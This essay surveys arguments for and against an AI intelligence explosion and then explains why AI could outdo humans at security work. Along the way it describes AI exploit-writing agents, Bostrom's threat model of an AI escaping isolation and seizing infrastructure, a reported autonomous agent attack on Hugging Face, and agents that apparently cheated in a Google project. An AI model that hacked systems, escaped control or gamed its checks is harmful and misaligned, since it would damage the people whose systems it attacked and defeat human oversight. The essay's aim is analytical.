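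Davidson and Houlden partly account for cleverer AI. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. This requires converting cleverness into an equivalent number of workers, and they had to estimate the conversion rate from small experiments and studies of human productivity. Adjusting for cleverness doubled their running estimate of r.

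The lower bound also assumes that AI can already do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption. If only people can do a certain task, running more copies of an AI will not speed it up, and the task may delay all the other research. More capable AI helps by reducing the share of work that only people can do. In this model, research capacity grows in the long run at the rate at which efficiency adds AI labour or the rate at which capability removes the human bottleneck, whichever is slower. Progress explodes only if that slower rate is enough to outweigh duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A company could therefore make large gains in efficiency without causing an explosion.

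Even unlimited efficiency might not produce superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose results a computer can check. Ord suggests that AI might stop improving at other kinds of work, no matter how much computation it had.

He gives a similar warning about time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task an AI can complete. An AI that never made a mistake on the routine computer work in METR's tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at creative work. Another AI might do far harder jobs with less computation.

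### The time between generations

The growth equation also simplifies by treating progress as continuous, so that each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, somebody has to find an improvement, test it and build it into a working system before it can help. Ord asks what happens when this takes time.

His example, which Chalmers also traced to Solomonoff, is a runaway in computer speed where successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. Solomonoff was more cautious in his own model.

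Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the cost of computing, which he took to halve every four years. He assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that someone would spend a fixed sum each year on machines that could do their work. If c is the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, then

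dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Both c and x start at 1, and 0.173 is the value that makes computing power per dollar double every four years when c is 1. R is the rate of spending, and it equals 1 if a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community. At that rate, c reaches infinity after four to five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the result by only about seventeen years, because cheaper computing eventually makes up for the smaller budget.

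Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. Instead of infinite growth, he predicted that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, similarly said that his series of shrinking doubling times only illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation.

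Ord used generation times to work out when growth could reach infinity. In the first case, every generation takes the same time, say three months. Only a finite number of generations can then occur by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the gains become. Growth could still be far faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity.

To reach infinity, the loop would have to complete infinitely many generations in a finite time. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, and it must shrink fast enough. Two years plus one year plus half a year, and so on, adds up to four years. But a year plus half a year plus a third of a year plus a quarter has no upper limit, even though each generation is shorter than the last. Ord's singularity theorem combines this with a condition on the gains. Capability reaches infinity at a finite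 date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to an infinite total.

Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, while each generation multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current value. Capability grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity. In another example, the generation times shrink only slightly faster, and the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. This process is much weaker, but its capability does reach infinity.

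Shrinking doubling times are therefore not a sign that infinity is near, because they also occur when each generation brings bigger gains but takes just as long as before. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, also notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot settle what happens later, so he wants the leading companies to report how long their generations take.

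He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software tools it uses. But those tools are a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. AI could shorten many of these delays, but each probably has some minimum.

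The two-year series changes completely if the doubling time has a minimum. The table shows how much faster computers become than they were at the start if the doubling time halves as before until it reaches that minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling time | After 4 years | After 5 years | Growth per year from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | | |
| 1 month | 64 times | About 260,000 times | About 4,100 times |
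| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 2 times |

If each generation takes at least some minimum time, growth eventually becomes an ordinary exponential, though it may be an extremely steep one. The length of that minimum matters far more than whether the equation reaches infinity. People might adapt to the growth if the minimum were a year, but if it were a month, growth would be so fast that the lack of a true infinity would hardly matter in practice.

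Training time is a difficulty for the faster forecasts. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. Their median estimate, an eightfold speed-up, would shorten this to about eleven days. Yet Davidson and colleagues allow about three months for training a new leading model. To keep that pace, a company would have to train models much more quickly, make most of its gains without full retraining, or fit about eight doublings into every new model. None of these is impossible, but a value of r above 1 does not guarantee any of them.

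Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. He uses the ratio of how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research to how quickly that research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, much as neutrons multiply in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor, while below 1 the effect fades. Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related threshold from an economic model.

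In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress but does not change the ratio. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that the loop is sustaining itself, and a company could cross the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. Burtsev also found that the ratio and the length of each cycle limit how fast improvements can build on one another. If the ratio is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how much effort the company adds. To go faster, it would have to shorten the cycle or raise the ratio. Several companies that learn from one another could also cross the threshold together, even if none would alone.

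### How an explosion would end

Ord combines the minimum generation time with an upper limit on capability to describe how an explosion might unfold. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time, so the growth rate rises. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches the limit on capability. Ord considers this course plausible if each generation improves capability by about the same proportion. If that proportion grew or shrank, the phases would have different shapes.

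The danger would exist even if progress did not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, society would get a decade of progress every year and have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond to them.

Growth could stop at several different heights. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was unfairly stacked against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system such as the weather.
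- **Resources.** Our solar system has only one star to supply energy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Chips.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other kind of AI would.
- **Training data.** People never write down much of what they know, so an AI might be very intelligent and still have no way to learn certain skills.
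- **The starting point.** Some weakness in the first AI to do the research might stop the process before it reached any of the other limits.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well below the first of these ceilings, and that different explosions might stop at different heights. People who discuss intelligence explosions often assume instead that the process would reach that ceiling, and so imagine a machine that knows everything and reasons perfectly. A software explosion would have to run on existing chips, so it would probably run into the limits of algorithms or data, or a weakness in the system it started from. If it stopped early, AI might be only modestly better than the researchers it replaced. If it reached the limits that Davidson and Houlden estimate, AI would learn between a million and ten million billion times as efficiently as when the explosion began.

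## The case that the loop slows down or stays ordinary

The growth equation can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on numbers that researchers can estimate only roughly. Some sceptics doubt that AI could keep improving fast enough for an explosion. Others think even rapid improvement would take a long time to change the world.

### How much growth the argument needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the growth that Good and his successors expect to follow. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would still take twenty years. People who predict an explosion therefore usually assume that growth will be faster than exponential and will last until machines are far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad considers this so unlikely at the outset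 that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

Thorstad thinks the existing arguments fall well short. Chalmers had pointed out that Turing helped to produce the computer even though his ability to design things was only somewhat above average. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring greater skill at design.

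Fast growth can also stop. Thorstad's example is human population, which Davidson and colleagues used to illustrate accelerating growth. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's objection is strongest against curves like Bostrom's, on which capability rises a thousandfold in under 18 months. It is weaker against the more modest explosions that Ord and GovAI describe, which do not need growth to reach infinity. The newer models also avoid the problem with Turing, because they measure how much research the machines do and contain no term for intelligence.

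### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Chip makers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

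The chip figures are compatible with an explosion. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times over that period. If the work needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold, each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. Eth and Davidson's reasoning implies that diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if each doubling takes at least 100% more. AI software may not follow the same pattern as chips, but a large fall in research productivity does not by itself show that the loop would slow down.

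Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponentially more computing power had brought only linear gains. The chess and Go results are partly due to the Elo scale, on which a linear rise in rating means exponentially better odds of winning. Thorstad invited defenders of the intelligence explosion to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said nobody had produced a plausible one.

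METR has since done so. The time horizon it measures has been doubling every few months, so the claim that performance improves linearly at best is out of date. But AI companies also used exponentially more compute over the same period, so the trend doesn't show that AI would keep improving at that rate on a fixed stock of chips.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, also argued from the history of science in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. But Chollet judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He concluded that self-improving processes run into bottlenecks and make roughly linear progress.

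Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He pointed out that the world economy also feeds on its own output and has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy without giving evidence. His better answer, elsewhere in the reply, was that every new scientist has to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI's knowledge can be copied. More efficient software also produces more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics does not produce more physicists, so the feedback is much more direct than anything in the history of science.

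Chollet argued more broadly that a mind cannot become arbitrarily intelligent on its own, because intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully learn to speak. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, which suggested to him that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do.

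He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. On this view, nothing is intelligent in general, only at particular tasks. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern to find, and the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at

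(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two thirds. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than always guessing 73%. A person is more general than the rule because they can also notice when a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than a person in the same way.

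Yudkowsky also denied that the cleverest humans show how far intelligence can go. He argued that all humans have nearly the same brain, and that nobody could have worked out from the cleverest chimpanzee that an ape with a better brain would walk on the Moon. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, which learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Within three days it was far better than any human player.

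AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture, but it had an unusually helpful environment. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play an enormous number of games, each with a clear winner. AI research has no such simulator, and its experiments take time and chips. AI can learn fastest where it gets quick and reliable results, so Chollet was right that a machine's surroundings matter, though he was wrong to think it must depend on them as heavily as a child does.

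### Slow steps

Thorstad argues that a single obstacle could hold back self-improvement, however quickly everything else went, because a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. In his example, if nine tenths of a job suddenly took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would be only ten times as fast.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, applies the same principle to AI research, his own field. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, but thinks that friction wastes more and more of the effort as companies add agents and compute. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents. Some people can make good use of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think up three or four hundred useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose the same solutions,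 so the range of ideas grows more slowly than the number of agents.

Lambert also thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can adjust a model until its score on one test improves, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without harming the model's other abilities. During his doctorate, many people were excited about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than that, but not to replace top researchers soon. Even if they did, people would still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, although he thinks AI might still become able to replace most remote workers.

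Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would waste much of the gain. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress about fifty times as fast. Davidson and Houlden allowed for a similar loss when they estimated a median eightfold speed-up from 900 times the research labour. The two sides disagree mainly about how severe the bottlenecks are. A shortage of chips for experiments may be the worst of them. A tenfold limit like the one in Thorstad's example would prevent runaway growth but still allow a decade of progress in a year.

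### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single AI system could get far ahead of everyone else. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which people throughout an economy make, sell and copy from one another. A project that relied on its own discoveries would have to invent more than the rest of the world. Hanson therefore expected AI to improve along with the economy.

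The history of AI fits his description, since most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes. However, a company running millions of AI researchers could make many of those changes itself. Larger groups also don't always beat smaller ones. Yudkowsky pointed to a chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with help from four strong players. MIRI published this as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently, though one chess game can't show how a single company would fare against a whole industry.

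Even if Hanson is right, AI progress as a whole could accelerate, because the feedback loop can run through several companies that learn from one another, as in Burtsev's model. Hanson's argument is a better reason to doubt that one company would dominate the world than to doubt an intelligence explosion.

### What improves itself

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks whether the "self" in self-improvement is a model, a group of agents or a whole company. He argues that recent models have improved so much at programming and mathematics because developers train them on tasks whose results a computer can check. Much of the work of building AI is programming, but a model that gets better at programming does not necessarily get better at deciding what to investigate. He compares a closed loop of near-identical agents to a microphone that picks up its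 own loudspeaker and turns every sound into a howl.

Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents could not simply repeat the answers. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the research. They made little use of feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed. But the experiment tested particular models, and it doesn't show that later ones would fail in the same way.

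People can also play a larger part in an AI project than a headline suggests. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google's staff had restarted the project with new safeguards after the agents seemed to cheat in an earlier run. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

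A feedback loop does not require one system that improves itself, however. The forum post *recursive self improvement is three different things* distinguishes improvements made through AI research from improvements to the software around a model, which can give the same model new abilities. Both can help with the next round of work, even if people take part every time. Salvaggio's question matters because those people may be the slowest step. If they are, the loop can run only as fast as they can work, until AI learns to do their part.

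El Louadi (2025), writing at the end of November in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that sixty years of work had produced "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. He said that experiments in self-improvement had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that every major advance had come from people.

His two graphs are weak evidence for this. The first shows AI improving smoothly, but he calculated the curve from the growth in training compute, using a fixed formula, so it could not have shown an acceleration caused by better algorithms. The second shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

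El Louadi's claim that there is no sign of feedback is now out of date. In November 2026, METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had made about two years of progress in one, and that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration. But his narrower claim, that no AI had kept improving itself without people, has held up better. Anthropic says its models cannot yet develop their successors fully autonomously, and one faster year does not show that each gain will lead to a larger one.

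### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about an intelligence explosion, partly according to where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked at technology firms or nonprofits.

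Many of the researchers took the feedback loop seriously without being convinced that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Most expected AI to take over research gradually, and seventeen described systems that would begin as programming assistants, become more independent and eventually make discoveries.

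Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student said that a few ideas matter enormously while most are mediocre, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the good ones.

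Both groups had reasons to lean the way they did. One academic said that colleagues who raised the subject risked being called "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors.

The study is more useful for understanding these views than for estimating how many researchers hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, so a researcher could doubt that one will happen and still expect progress to speed up with people involved.

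Of the twenty who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Such AI might therefore improve a great deal before most people could use it.

### From invention to adoption

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change society slowly even if the technology improves fast. They separate invention from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, the spread of that product through society. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, using it in a better tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Companies have to develop products, reorganise their work and deal with regulators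 along the way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their view, describes a "long causal chain" between more capable AI and its effects on society.

They also deny that greater capability automatically gives an AI more power, since a very intelligent system could still do little if nobody gave it money, access or authority. The commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that, in their view, safety depends largely on institutions, incentives and regulation.

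*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first, but sees no reason to conclude that AI will develop as earlier technologies did. Slow diffusion also holds back the feedback loop less than it does the wider economy, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for law firms or hospitals to buy it. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. His argument is therefore mainly about how quickly AI affects society, and it doesn't show that the loop will slow down.

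It is also less reassuring about computer security than about jobs because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, attackers don't have to wait for large organisations to adopt AI. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view that AI will affect employment slowly, but thinks the risk of cyber attacks and biological weapons justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that rivals could match the leading models within months, so restrictions on a few companies would not work for long. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society, but that would also be slow, because organisations would have to adopt new tools and change how they work.

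## Why a superintelligence would surpass humans at security work

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it would be better at security than any human. But a real AI produced by a feedback loop might be brilliant at some things and mediocre at others, so we need a separate reason to expect it to be good at security.

Bostrom included hacking among six abilities he called superpowers, along with improving AI, strategy, manipulating people, inventing technology and making money. He thought hacking would let an AI take over other people's computers for their computing power, escape from a computer its developers had isolated, steal money, and seize control of infrastructure or military robots. The extra computing power could make the AI more capable still, so hacking might contribute to an intelligence explosion as well as result from one.

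*Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, explains that an AI has a superpower in his sense only if it is substantially better at a task than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could be better than every human security expert and still not meet this standard, because the experts would have AI of their own.

Bostrom thought an AI at the start of the loop might be good at mathematics and programming but weak at much else. It could then use its skill at AI research to give itself the abilities it lacked. But he assumed that a full superintelligence would excel at all six superpowers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that a large gain in intelligence might not bring an equally large gain in power. A superintelligence might dominate the world if it were to a person as a person is to a mouse, but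 Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant, which is smarter than a mouse but doesn't dominate mice.

His objection has less force in security than in most fields, because of the kind of work it is.

### Flaws as mistakes in reasoning

Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* describes software bugs as mistakes in deciding what a program should do or in writing it. Modern applications generally have hundreds or thousands of bugs. Most are too obscure for ordinary users to run into, but some are vulnerabilities.

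Programmers make these mistakes partly because the parts of a program interact. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have over a billion. Nobody can think through them all, so programmers rely on assumptions, such as that no reader will try to renew a library book for 5,000 weeks. Finding a vulnerability means finding an assumption that can fail. An AI that could keep more of a program in mind and follow each assumption further should find flaws that people miss. Many remain, since experts still discover serious flaws in software that other experts have studied for years.

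Better reasoning helps an attacker less when the way in is simple. An attacker doesn't need a superintelligence to break into an office network that is missing last year's patches, or to log in with a password that an employee gave to a stranger.

### Results that a computer can check

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes agents he built on two leading models of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He asked them to write exploits for a vulnerability in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. Another of his agents had discovered the vulnerability, and nobody had published an exploit for it. He set six versions of the task, with different goals and protections.

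The agents produced more than forty distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six versions and Opus 4.5 solved four. The agents solved most versions in under an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest version took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other attempts Heelan ran at the same time.

He thinks AI can do a task on an industrial scale if the task meets two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires suitable tools and enough ability to learn from what it tries. Second, there must be a fast, accurate and automatic way to check the result. Exploits meet the second condition unusually well, because an exploit makes a program do something it should not be able to do, and a computer only has to check whether the program has done it.

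Automatic checking makes even unreliable attempts useful, because nobody has to read the failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and five hundred have a chance of over 99%. But repetition doesn't help if the AI has no chance of solving the problem on any attempt. A more intelligent AI can solve the same problems in fewer attempts, and can also solve some that were previously out of reach.

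As the tasks got harder, Heelan could keep getting solutions by paying for more computation, and the models were still finding them when his budget ran out. He expects that a government's or criminal group's ability to break into computers will soon depend on how much AI it can run instead of how many hackers it employs.

Developers can also use the same check to train better models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion, describes a method that helped AlphaGo master Go. A system first spends a lot of computation searching for good answers. Its developers then train a new version to reach those answers with much less computation, and the new version starts its own search with more skill. Chollet's point about surroundings favours AI here, because developers can easily run a program millions of times, as they can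 a game of Go.

Heelan's experiment does not show that AI had surpassed the best human experts. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent programs in Chrome and Firefox. The agents got past its protections by combining gaps in new ways, but the gaps were already known and human experts use them too. Heelan urged AI companies to use billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on targets as hard as Firefox, and to publish the results even if the agents found nothing.

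### Copies that work in parallel

A company can run as many copies of an AI that is good at security as its chips allow, and the copies don't get tired. The Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, which is more than a thousand times Google's workforce. The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036. Eth and Davidson's figure of hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading model in 2025 is a better guide to the near future.

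An AI could outperform the whole security profession before it could match the profession's best member, because security work is easy to divide among copies of the AI. Each copy can examine a different program, or a different part of the same one, and an automatic check can pick out the successes. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.

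Large numbers of copies help less if they all think alike, as Lambert warned. A thousand copies may all overlook a flaw that a smaller group of people with different training might find.

### What programmers and hackers have in common

A programmer repairing unfamiliar software reads the code, forms a theory about what it does, runs it, and revises the theory when the result surprises them. Heelan's agents did much the same when they wrote exploits. AI research also consists largely of writing and running code, so a company trying only to speed up its own research might accidentally produce an AI that is good at hacking. In *AI 2027*, this happens in late 2025, when training an AI to write programs and use the web also teaches it to hack well.

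Heelan's results fit this idea because he used general-purpose models, not ones built for security. They don't prove it, since Anthropic and OpenAI may also have trained those models on security problems. A better test would be to give one of two identical models extra training in ordinary programming and see whether it became better than the other at finding flaws.

### When a mistake ends the attempt

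An attacker can write an exploit on their own computer, where failed attempts have no consequences. But they have to get into a network, move around in it and copy its data while the defenders may be watching. A mistake can alert the defenders, who can then shut the attacker out for good. Heelan therefore thought his experiment was much weaker evidence about network intrusion.

Repeated attempts help a lot offline, but in a live system each one risks detection. Suppose a break-in takes twenty steps, and the attacker has a 95% chance of avoiding detection at each. The chance of getting through all twenty is only 36%. Raising it to 90% would require a chance of about 99.5% at every step. An AI that often has brilliant ideas but makes a careless mistake in one step out of twenty would do very well offline but badly in a live system.

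Few attackers publish their results, so Heelan suggested watching whether AI can take over site reliability engineering, the job of keeping a company's online services running. Like intruders, these engineers work on live systems where one mistake, such as deleting the main database, can be a disaster. If general-purpose AI could do their job, it could probably do much of an intruder's work too. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

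More direct evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company said an autonomous system of agents had driven the attack "end to end". OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the agents took more than 17,000 actions within hours.

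This answers much of Heelan's doubt about whether AI could do such work at all. It also suggests that acting on live systems can be less risky for an attacker than his description implies. If each of the 17,000 actions had carried a one in 10,000 chance of ending the attack, the agents would have got through them all less than a fifth of the time, so most of the actions were probably safer than that. But one successful attack doesn't show how often such attacks fail, or how agents would do against a better-defended target.

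### Narrow and broad abilities

An AI could become superb at AI research but improve little at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback loop to continue.

Their condition is easiest to see with two numbers. Let *S* be the percentage by which dA/dt, the speed of algorithmic progress, rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The loop accelerates if *S* is above 1. A broad ability accelerates with it only if

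*S* + *p* > 1

where *p* describes how the benefit to that ability changes as algorithms improve. If every 1% gain in efficiency improves the ability by the same percentage as before, *p* is zero, and the ability accelerates along with the loop. But suppose that *S* is 1.2 and that the benefit shrinks by 0.3% with every 1% gain in efficiency. The sum is then 0.9. Algorithms improve faster and faster, while growth in the broad ability slows down. This could happen if developers ran short of the data needed to teach that ability.

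Cunningham and colleagues call the model's sharp boundary between the two kinds of ability a strong simplification. They think it plausible that a narrow acceleration would extend to programming. If it did, much of security would benefit too, because security work has more in common with AI research than most other work does.

| Work | What shows whether it succeeded | Typical wait | Overlap with AI research |
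|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit | An automatic check | Seconds | Large |
| Working unnoticed in a live network | Whether the defenders react | Hours to months | Moderate |
| Developing a drug | Trials in patients | Years | Small |
| Persuading an organisation to install patches promptly | What its staff do | Months | Small |

In one respect, writing exploits suits an AI even better than AI research does. Testing a new training method can take thousands of chips, but testing an exploit usually takes one ordinary computer. An AI could therefore become superhuman at writing exploits even if its progress in AI research had stalled.

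Other security work depends on broader knowledge. A computer can easily check that the library's website accepts a renewal of 5,000 weeks, but recognising this as a flaw requires knowledge of the library's rules. Automatic checks work best when nobody could have intended the result, as when a program meant only to display pictures deletes files. Understanding what an organisation wants, deceiving its staff, and deciding which of a thousand flaws to repair first are harder to practise by trial and error.

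AI research might also depend on a skill much narrower than programming. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and an AI could use this skill to tune training methods without getting better at understanding other people's programs. The self-improvement loop could then speed up with little effect on security. This seems unlikely while AI companies rely on general-purpose agents that write and repair code.

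An attacker doesn't need every skill, however. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argued that people had concentrated too much on superintelligence, and that an AI could be dangerous with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, even if it was no better than a person at most things. The level of skill it would need depends on the defences it faces. On this view, the gap between narrow and broad abilities is a stronger objection to predictions of superintelligence than to the claim that AI will surpass human experts at finding flaws and writing exploits.

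An AI company could also train an AI to overcome its weaknesses. In *AI 2027*, once AI has taken over programming, the company uses it to build many exercises in skills that are harder to check, such as choosing research projects and coordinating big teams. Bostrom expected an AI to broaden its own abilities in a similar way. This approach depends on finding a reliable way to score such exercises.

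### How theft could change who runs the loop

Computer security also affects who can take part in an intelligence explosion. A company stores a trained model's adjustable numbers, called its weights, as a file. Producing that file takes an enormous amount of computation, but anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model, train it further, and use it for AI research.

*AI 2027* illustrates how valuable this could be. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-1 that makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. A Chinese rival that stole Agent-1 could speed up its own research by nearly as much. China's leaders think they may succeed only once, so they can either steal Agent-1 or wait for a better AI and risk OpenBrain improving its security in the meantime. They wait, then in February 2027 steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's progress.

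China is still behind after the theft. In the scenario, it has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, so it can run fewer copies and fewer experiments. The United States retaliates with cyber attacks, but they do little immediate damage because the Chinese project has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

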